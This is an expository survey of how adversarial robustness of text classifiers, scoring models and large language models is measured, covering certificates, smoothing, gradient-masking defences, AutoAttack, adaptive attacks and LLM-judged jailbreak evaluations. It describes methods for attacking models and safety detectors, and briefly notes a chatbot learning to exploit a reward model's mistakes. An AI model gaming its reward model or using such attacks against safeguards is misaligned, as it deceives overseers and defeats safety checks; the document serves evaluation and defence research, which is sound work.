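The table shows some of the 2019 results for long film reviews and textual entailment. Data augmentation means adding randomly altered copies of the training texts. The attention model compares the words of the two sentences in an entailment pair.

| Data and model | Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, CNN | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
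| Reviews, CNN | Data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Reviews, CNN | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Reviews, LSTM | Interval bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Entailment, attention model | Ordinary | 1.4% | 40.3% |
| Entailment, attention model | Data augmentation | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| Entailment, attention model | Interval bounds | 72.4% | 73.7% |

For the CNN with interval training, the two bounds differ by only eight of the 1,000 reviews, so they give its robust accuracy on this sample almost exactly. For the entailment model with data augmentation, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. The low certified accuracy may come from ranges that are too wide rather than from many errors by the model, since nothing in its training kept the ranges narrow.

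Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. But interval training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long.

The method hasn't scaled well to larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

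### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the substitutes on the list. Suppose an attacker replaces "funny" with "droll", a rarer word that isn't in the table for "Funny warm film" and that the linear classifier scores at −0.4. The classifier then labels "Droll cosy picture" negative, because its total is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. The proof for the other 27 texts is still correct. If the evaluator had put "droll" on the list, the lowest total would have been −0.4 and the certificate would have failed.

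Jia and colleagues base their lists of allowed replacements on those in Alzantot's genetic attack. They found that 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no neighbours, so the certificate holds only if an attacker leaves those words unchanged. It also doesn't cover inserted words, deleted words or typing errors. The list is fixed in advance for each original text, so the allowed replacements don't depend on the order of changes, but an attacker could use synonyms from a thesaurus that aren't on the list.

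An evaluator can certify robustness to other changes by listing them. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) covers character replacements as well as synonyms. But longer lists produce wider ranges, so a guarantee that covers more changes usually holds for fewer inputs.

### Bounds on slopes, and two recent figures

Another approach limits how fast a model's output can change. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) computes a number M_j for each input coordinate j, such that the slope of the output F in that direction never exceeds M_j. If a substitution changes the coordinates by δ_j, then

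|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j|.

If F is the correct label's lead over its rival, the label can't change when the right-hand side is smaller than the lead. With a lead of 2.0, a right-hand side of 1.5 is therefore enough for a proof, but 2.5 is not. The paper adds the M_j to the training loss to make them smaller, which cut their total for one LSTM from 96.50 to 45.33. A smaller total makes certificates more likely, but certifying an input still requires comparing the bound with the lead.

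*S-GBT*, from 2026, extends this method by also limiting curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. Its bound adds a term to the earlier one:

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where T_jk limits the curvature. The added term is never negative, and the M_j already hold for every input, so the shorter inequality is true as well. For a given model, the longer one can't certify anything that the shorter one doesn't. The extra term could still help during training if it leads to a model with smaller slopes.

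The paper claims a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo texts, 23.4 points above the earlier method. But the 90.7% is a CNN's accuracy under a particle swarm attack, which normally gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas certification gives a lower bound. The attack's HowNet replacements may also fall outside the paper's set of permitted texts, so the figure isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound for that set.

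The CNN's clean accuracy is only 63.3%. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy if both are shares of all inputs, but *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack on 1,000 inputs that the model already gets right. The earlier paper used 1,000 random test inputs. Multiplying *S-GBT*'s figures by clean accuracy converts them to shares of all inputs, so they can be compared with the earlier paper's. The table does this for the particle swarm attack.

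| Data and model | Earlier method, share of all inputs | *S-GBT*, share of correct inputs | *S-GBT*, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Long film reviews, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo texts, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo texts, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

After conversion, the 23.4-point gain on Yahoo becomes a loss of about 10 points. The converted figure for *S-GBT* is lower than the earlier method's in all 12 comparisons (three attacks, two models and two datasets), though in one the difference is less than a point.

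### Randomised smoothing

Smoothing gives a guarantee without following ranges through the network. It makes many random versions of a text, runs the base classifier f on each, and returns the most frequent label. *CluCERT* (2025) writes the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the label c with the largest P[f(T(x)) = c],

where T(x) is a random version of x, in which some words are masked and replaced with similar ones. The guarantee applies to g and not to f.

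The reason a guarantee is possible is easiest to see when T simply hides each word with probability m. Suppose an attacker changes d words. With probability m^d, all of them are hidden, and f then receives exactly the same text as before the attack. The probability of the correct label can therefore fall by at most 1 − m^d. If it starts at p, the smoothed classifier is certain to keep the label as long as

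p − (1 − m^d) > 1/2.

With m = 0.9 and p = 0.75, changing two words can lower p to 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56 at worst, and changing three can lower it to 0.479, so the guarantee holds for two changed words but not for three. This version covers any replacement words, but it hides nine words in ten, so f has to classify a 20-word review from about two words. The evaluator also has to estimate p from a sample of random versions, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

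Smoothing works with any model because it uses only the outputs of f. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) notes that SAFER, an early smoothing method, works with any model. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that another smoothing method, CISS, reached certified accuracies of 76.45% on long film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews. It also found that SAFER lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82% for a modest gain in robustness.

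SAFER draws its random replacements from lists of synonyms, and its guarantee covers only replacements on those lists. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* reports that a BERT model with SAFER had 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler on long film reviews, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT without a defence. Many of TextFooler's replacements may not be on SAFER's lists, so the guarantee can still hold despite the low accuracy.

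Recent work has extended smoothing to large language models, but the guarantees cover only a few changed tokens. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified safety detectors, which label requests harmful or safe, by randomly replacing tokens. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the request. For one based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only an added stretch of text. Attacks gave much looser bounds for these defences, partly because the randomness made it harder to search for successful changes.

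These guarantees allow any replacement, so the assumption that replacements preserve the correct label matters again. Changing two tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a detector certified to keep its verdict will flag both requests. That may be an acceptable mistake for a safety detector, but it would be an ordinary error for a sentiment classifier, since one "not" can reverse a review.

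## When an attack fails, is the model robust or the attack weak?

Without a proof, a failed attack could mean either that no permitted change makes the model err on that input or that the attack missed one that does. Some defences interfere with an attack's scoring or search without fixing the model's errors, which raises accuracy under attack but not robust accuracy.

The longest record of such defences comes from research on image classifiers, most of it from 2018 to 2020. The usual attack of that period was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less sure of the correct label, and repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it:

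x_(k+1) = P(x_k + η × sign(∇L(x_k))).

Here η is the step size, and P brings the image back within the permitted distance ε if a step goes too far. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is often 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. PGD works only if the gradient ∇L points towards an error.

### Stopping the attack without removing the errors

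*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the model, and none offered a proof. Seven defences worked by making the gradients useless. New attacks that stayed within the original papers' limits on changes lowered accuracy to 9% or less on six of these and to 55% on the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, though with different limits on the changes.

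**Flat or misleading gradients** disable the scoring component. Suppose a defence rounds the model's loss to one decimal place. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started. But an attacker who compares two images that are further apart may find a loss of 0.2 for one and 0.5 for the other, and move towards the second. Random search, or any other attack that uses the model's scores without gradients, will reveal this kind of defence.

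**Preprocessing** defences may clean an image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f. An attacker who works on f alone is testing the wrong model, and g may remove the changes. If the attacker includes g, there may be no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran each image through both g and f, but calculated the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged, which is accurate enough because g(x) is close to x. When they also left g out of the forward calculation, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

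A defence can include such a step by accident. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a defence that took the exponential of its outputs and then the logarithm. The two operations cancel mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them broke the defence.

Randomness can make an attack choose the worse of two candidates. Suppose two changed inputs have true scores of 0.60 and 0.55, and each query adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one query per candidate, the attack picks the worse one 36% of the time. Averaging 20 queries per candidate reduces this to 6%. Gradient attacks can average gradients in the same way.

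An evaluator should also submit the unchanged input several times. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with a randomised classifier of handwritten digits, it misclassified an ordinary test image 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could succeed by resending the same image until the model made a mistake.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence processes the input in a long loop, because computing them involves multiplying many derivatives together. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

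### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack has failed because of its gradients:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
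- A larger permitted change doesn't increase the success rate.

An attacker with more information or freedom should do at least as well as one with less. If it does worse, the attack isn't using that advantage effectively.

Some researchers later treated the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the checklist of signs doesn't cover every case. They focused mainly on defences that add random noise to the network. The checklist can give a reason to improve the attack, but passing it doesn't establish that the model is robust.

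### Taking AutoAttack apart

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the standard cross-entropy loss and the other the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's scores.

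Cross-entropy has a weakness that DLR was designed to avoid. Let z_y be the correct label's logit and p_y its probability. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where the sum covers the wrong labels. If p_y is very close to 1, all these weights are close to zero. DLR divides one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

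Suppose a model gives an image the logits 3, 1 and 0, where 3 is for the correct label. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the scaled model makes the same decisions on every image.

| Logits | 1 − p_y | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.156 | −2 / 3 |
| 30, 10, 0 | about 2 × 10^−9 | −20 / 30 = −2 / 3 |
| 300, 100, 0 | about 10^−87 | −200 / 300 = −2 / 3 |

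PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But the smallest positive number in single precision is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the weights in the last row as zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The gradient of DLR doesn't change with the scale, because its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a 2019 defence that controls a network's level sets, the surfaces on which its output is constant. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

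The table shows accuracy under each of the four attacks for that defence and three others, all tested on CIFAR-10 with a permitted change of about 8/255. One of the others replaces the usual loss during training. Another, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Defence | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
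|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Level sets, 2019 | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Different training loss, 2020 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The four attacks give nearly the same results on the model with adversarial training, but each of the other defences stops at least one of them. FAB failed on every image that the k-Winners-Take-All model had classified correctly, while random search succeeded on most of them.

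Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the other model, it was 0.03 points higher. They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 random draws in three tests but not in the other six, because randomness had little influence on those models. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

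The new loss contributed more than the new step size. Croce and Hein tested all four combinations of old and new loss and step size on 43 of the models. The table shows average accuracy under attack.

| Step size | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.0% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss lowered accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while adjusting the step size lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9. On the few models where ordinary PGD clearly beat Auto-PGD, it usually used huge steps of 2ε. Steps that large amount to a guided random search, so their success is another sign that the gradients are poor.

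An attack sometimes fails because the model is robust. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one classifier of handwritten digits to 93.96%, and the classifier's developers had proved a lower bound of 93.32% on its accuracy under such attacks. AutoAttack therefore missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images.

### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack uses the same components against every model, whereas an adaptive attack changes them to suit the defence. By 2020, nearly all papers proposing a defence included some adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 recent defences they examined. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

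Tramèr and colleagues first attacked k-Winners-Take-All with 400 steps of PGD instead of the original 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance. They then plotted the loss around ordinary images and found that tiny changes to an image switched different parts of the network on and off. Each gradient was correct only in a very small region, so more steps couldn't fix the attack.

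They replaced each gradient with an average over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image. After 100 steps with these averages, accuracy was 0% for a model with ordinary training and 0.16% for one with adversarial training. The original paper had reported 13.1% and 50.0%. Adversarial training without the defence gives more than 0.16% accuracy, so adding the defence made the model less robust.

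Croce and Hein found that, on a sample of 500 images, Square Attack with more queries and restarts lowered the accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All model they tested from 20.4% to 8.0%. They may have tested a different version of the defence than Tramèr and colleagues did, because the original figures differ slightly. Even so, AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% was far above the robust accuracy.

An attack can also fail because its goal function is wrong. One of the 13 defences rejected an image if the model's output changed too much when random noise was added to it. PGD made the classifier err, but with unusually high confidence, which the detector could recognise. The original evaluation averaged PGD's gradients over the noise, but this still rewarded high confidence, so even a perfect search would have found images that the detector could recognise.

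Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and changed x until the two had similar logits, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A stronger version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. Once the attack also averaged this new loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

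An attack on a text classifier with a detector, such as the one Tuck and Verma built, would also have to include the detector's output in its candidate score. An attack that searches only for a wrong label may stop at a text that the detector rejects, even though a slightly different text would have fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

### The same checks for text

Most text attacks don't follow gradients step by step, but defences can disturb their components in similar ways.

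| Obstacle | What it disturbs in a text attack | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading gradients | The ranking of positions by gradient | Rank by deletion, then in random order |
| Saturated probabilities | Candidate scores and deletion rankings | Divide the logits by a constant, or compare logits directly |
| Random outputs | The choice between candidates | Average several queries per text, without cached results |
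| A spelling corrector or other preprocessing | Scores from gradients or a surrogate model | Include the preprocessing when calculating scores |

With TextAttack's cache switched on, one unusual answer from a random model stands for that text throughout the attack.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* shows that saturation affects text classifiers too. An overconfident model can look more robust than it is, whether the overconfidence is accidental or deliberate. The paper recommends dividing the logits by a number called the temperature when testing the model. For example, two candidates with leads of 12 and 10 for the correct label both have a probability that rounds to 1.0000, but at a temperature of 10 the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.73, so the attack can identify which candidate is closer to an error. Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted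 labels, so any extra errors the attack finds were already there.

The warning signs from image research are less reliable evidence of hidden gradients in text models, because a random order can beat gradient ranking without them. In the experiments by Yoo and colleagues, it did so by 14 points on textual entailment with HowNet's substitutes, against an ordinary BERT model without a defence.

Running the attack with no limits on its changes is a clearer test of whether it works. In the study by Berger and colleagues, full greedy search without filters fooled BERT on every film-review sentence. If the same search fails on a defended model, the evaluator should suspect the attack, unless the model gives every text the same label. The unrestricted run doesn't measure robustness, because the changes will alter the correct label of many texts.

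### Does training against one attack protect against another?

Adversarial training held up better than most other defences for image models. For text models, though, the training examples usually come from one attack recipe, so the model may learn to resist little besides that attack.

In their 2020 paper on TextAttack, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 film-review sentences. After some ordinary training, they replaced the sentences with attacked versions, which they regenerated from time to time. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under four attacks. The "few typos" attack can misspell only a limited number of words.

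| Training | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Few typos | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.30% | 23.46% | 2.23% | 59.01% | 25.51% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.38% | 35.07% | 4.78% | 57.08% | 27.63% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 44.74% | 13.42% | 58.28% | 32.77% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 40.09% | 29.63% | 52.60% | 39.36% |

After 75 epochs (passes through the training data) with DeepWordBug's misspellings, that attack's success rate fell from 70% to 39%, while TextFooler's fell only from 97% to 82%. Protection was narrow even against misspellings, since the few-typos attack's success rate fell by only about three points and accuracy under that attack was slightly lower than before the training.

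Training with TextFooler reduced DeepWordBug's success rate to 35%, lower than the rate after 75 epochs of training with DeepWordBug itself, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

Attacks that produce realistic text take longer to run, so developers may prefer to train with faster ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training with unrealistic attacks protects models against realistic ones. They counted DeepWordBug as unrealistic because a spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. DeepWordBug took 0.15 seconds per example and TextFooler took 0.7.

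They trained DistilBERT classifiers for one epoch on ordinary text and four on attacked text. The table shows accuracy under attack for each kind of training.

| Data | Test attack | Ordinary training | DeepWordBug training | TextFooler training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film-review sentences | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
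| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

DeepWordBug training achieved between 12% and 56% of the improvement from TextFooler training. Extending it to 20 epochs didn't close the gap, so its lower compute use couldn't make up for the less useful examples. Dyrmishi and colleagues report 16.94 points as the largest disadvantage, but their results for TextFooler on tweets show a difference of 24 points.

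They also conclude that training with one realistic attack protects against others. The evidence covers only TextFooler and PWWS, which both replace words with synonyms and use a greedy search. Many readers thought TextFooler's changes altered the meaning, so "realistic" mostly means that the text contains real words.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the gap to where the examples lie in the model's internal vector space. DeepWordBug's examples were clustered more tightly, so they gave the model less variety. For positive film reviews, their measure of spread was 72% higher for TextFooler. But this measure adds up the distances of all successful examples from their centre, so an attack with more successes gets a higher total even if its examples are no more spread out. The average distance would be a better test.

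In botnet detection, training on unrealistic examples protected the model as well as training on realistic ones. FENCE, the realistic attack, changes features of network traffic within constraints such as the minimum size of a packet. PGD takes less computation and doesn't enforce those constraints. On one dataset, training with either attack raised accuracy under FENCE from 0% to 100%. PGD's examples changed the features in nearly the same direction as FENCE's, which could explain the result. For malware, where a realistic example took over 20,000 times as long to produce, training with unrealistic examples didn't protect the model.

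The 100% score for botnets needs further checks, because FENCE follows gradients and the training may have made those gradients less useful to the attack. The test also used only botnet traffic, so a model that flagged all traffic would score 100% too. On another dataset, the PGD-trained model scored 63.5 on a measure of how well it separates botnet from normal traffic, where guessing scores 50. Testing with a larger permitted change and counting false alarms would help rule out both explanations.

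### Old adversarial texts and new attacks

An evaluator can also overestimate the effect of adversarial training by reusing old adversarial examples. Yoo and Qi tested a BERT model trained with A2T, their synonym attack, on texts that had fooled an ordinary BERT model. They also ran new attacks on both models. The table shows the results for TextFooler.

| Data | Trained model's accuracy on old TextFooler texts | New attack's success, ordinary model | New attack's success, trained model |
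|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 94.0% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Film-review sentences | 57.6% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 87.2% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| Textual entailment | 42.0% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

The training mostly changed which texts cause errors. The trained model got 87.2% of the old Yelp texts right, while the ordinary model gets them all wrong. But a new TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often on the trained model than on the ordinary one. A second ordinary BERT model, trained with a different random seed, would be a useful control because it might also get many of the old texts right.

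The protection depended on the attack as well as the data. On long film reviews, the success rate of the particle swarm attack fell from 43.8% to 16.5%, a much larger relative drop than TextFooler's. Yoo and Qi found that training lowered the success rate in 59 of 64 cases, across two target models, two kinds of training, four datasets and four attacks from earlier papers. Many of the reductions were only one or two percentage points.

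### Can adaptive attacks be standardised?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. This makes defences hard to compare. If experts spend a month attacking one defence and a day attacking another, the second may look more robust only because it received less attention.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning, partly because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had produced poor evaluations. But they describe it as a minimum test and don't claim that it finds every error. An evaluator can therefore use a standard attack to compare models and an adaptive attack to look for further errors in each.

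According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image defences, covered more than 120 defence models by then and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate. The same paper presents a method that automatically chooses combinations of attacks from AutoAttack's components. The method can find a better mixture of existing attacks, but it wouldn't by itself show that a detector requires a new goal function.

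The results of standard tests also depend on the software. *AttackBench* (2024) compares libraries' implementations of gradient attacks on images, with a budget of 2,000 queries for each. Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. Others need a limit ε on the size of the change, set in advance, so AttackBench tries ten limits to find the smallest that works, with about 200 queries for each. It records how close the attack comes to the smallest known change, as well as its success rate, running time and number of forward and backward passes. A similar comparison for text would be useful, because some published attacks and their TextAttack versions differ by more than ten points.

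Adaptive attacks are easier to document when they consist of replaceable parts. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new kinds of tools for their 13 attacks. They changed how PGD estimated gradients to attack k-Winners-Take-All, and changed its loss to attack the noise detector. An evaluator of a text defence can similarly replace one component of a published recipe and run the original as a control with the same query budget. Other researchers can then repeat the test and see how much the adaptation contributed.

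## What is measured when the target is a large language model?

A large language model can choose among fixed labels, score texts for ranking, or write free text. To attack it, an evaluator has to replace some parts of the usual pipeline, and the replacements depend on the model's task.

| Use of the model | Replaces the correct label | Replaces the label's probability | Replaces the validity constraint |
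|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Nothing: the dataset's label still applies | The probability of the label's wording, or its frequency over repeated answers | The input must keep its label, and changed instructions must still set the same task |
| Text scorer | A human judgement of which text should score higher | The model's score | The changed text must still deserve its original rank |
| Writer of free text | A definition of an unacceptable response, which a judge applies | The judge's score, or the probability of a compliant opening | Usually no limit on the input, but the response must answer the original request |

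### Language models as classifiers

Clean accuracy and attack success rate keep their meaning when the task has fixed labels. PromptBench, a benchmark described in the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), covers eight language tasks, with a dataset for each. It changes prompts at the level of characters, words, sentences or meaning. Belde and colleagues also used Llama 3 as a classifier and attacked it with the same synonyms they used against the smaller models.

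An attacker can change the instructions given to a large language model, which a BERT classifier doesn't have. Because the same instructions accompany every input, one misleading change can cause errors across a whole dataset.

The evaluator also needs a rule for answers that match no label. Suppose a model classifies 900 inputs correctly. After an attack, it gives a wrong label for 100 of them and an answer that matches no label for another 50. The attack's success rate is 11% if only wrong labels count and 17% if answers that match no label count too.

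### Models that score texts

A retriever finds passages that may answer a query, and a reranker sorts them by relevance. A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, argue that a successful attack is easier to define for these models than for models that generate free text. People have already judged which passages are relevant and which responses are better, so an attack succeeds if it makes the model score an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or a worse response above a better one.

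The targets were a retriever built on BERT, a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters and a reward model with 3 billion. Some attacks edited a text that should lose, such as an irrelevant passage or the response people liked less. The edits were simple changes to characters and words, gradient-based swaps from HotFlip, or swaps proposed by a masked language model. These attacks succeeded if the edited passage ranked first or the edited response outscored the one people preferred.

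Other attacks inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a preferred response, and succeeded if the score rose at all. Another attack, used on retrievers and rerankers, inserted the query into an irrelevant passage and succeeded only if that passage then ranked first.

The changed text can differ in meaning from the original, but an irrelevant passage must stay irrelevant. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the masked model's swaps turn a passage about trees into one that mentions craving coffee. The new passage doesn't answer the question, but it is closer to the topic, so a small rise in its score would be reasonable.

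Tamber and colleagues then trained copies of each model against different manipulations. The table shows attack success rates on the reranker, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, the maximum. PGD training changes the words' numerical vectors instead of the words themselves.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
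|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% |
| PGD | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Insertions | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| All four combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

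Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against the others, but almost none against inserted sentences. Training against insertions nearly eliminated successful sentence insertions but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with edits. For the reward model, however, training against insertions lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, and combined training lowered it to 62.7%.

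The combined training had little effect on performance on ordinary tasks. The reranker's average rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Larger models weren't reliably more robust. In a separate test of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

The attacks could test up to 256 candidates per step for 512 steps, or 131,072 per text. With a budget of at most 8,192 candidates, training against simple edits seemed to lower the success rate of attacks on the retriever much more than it did with the full budget. But many of the attacks that failed under the small budget would have succeeded with more steps. The number of steps an attack needs is therefore more informative than the success rate when nearly every attack eventually succeeds.

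A chatbot in training can itself exploit a reward model's mistakes by learning to write responses that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had undergone combined training. In one comparison, the second chatbot won 46.3% of the time, lost 42.6% and tied 11.1%. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the responses, so this result also depends on how reliable its judgments are.

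### Free text needs a judge

Safety evaluations of free text usually test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. Early studies of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) searched responses for particular phrases, according to *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Most later studies have a second language model judge whether a response is harmful, and use its verdict as the goal function.

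An attack may guide its search with a score that doesn't directly measure whether the response is harmful. Many attacks try to make the response begin with a fixed phrase of agreement. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object that a model that normally agrees in other words will look more robust than it is. A model can also begin by agreeing and then refuse, so producing the phrase doesn't guarantee a harmful response.

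Researchers rarely impose validity constraints on the input when the target is a large language model, because a dangerous response is a failure whatever the input was, whereas a classifier's correct label depends on the input. Rando and colleagues note that some successes are then trivial, for example when a model only repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied.

The evaluator also has to check that the original requests are harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from an earlier study that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly violated the policies, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. A model that answers harmless requests gets a high attack success rate without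 doing anything unsafe.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

Let α be the true share of harmful responses. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate f is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Adding the two kinds of flagged response gives

observed rate = s × α + f × (1 − α).

Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. If 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the judge flags 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, so the observed rate is 13.5% when the true rate is 10%. If only 20 are harmful, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the other 980, so the observed rate is 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. The true rate fell by 80%, but the observed rate fell by about half. A model that never gives a harmful response would still have an observed rate of 5%.

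When the true rate is high, missed harmful responses outnumber false alarms, so the judge understates it. The same judge would measure a true rate of 80% as 73%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when the true rate α equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is one third here. Below one third, the judge overstates the true rate.

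Solving the first equation for α gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

α = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

For an observed rate of 6.7%, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. To estimate s and f, the evaluator needs responses that people and the judge have both labelled.

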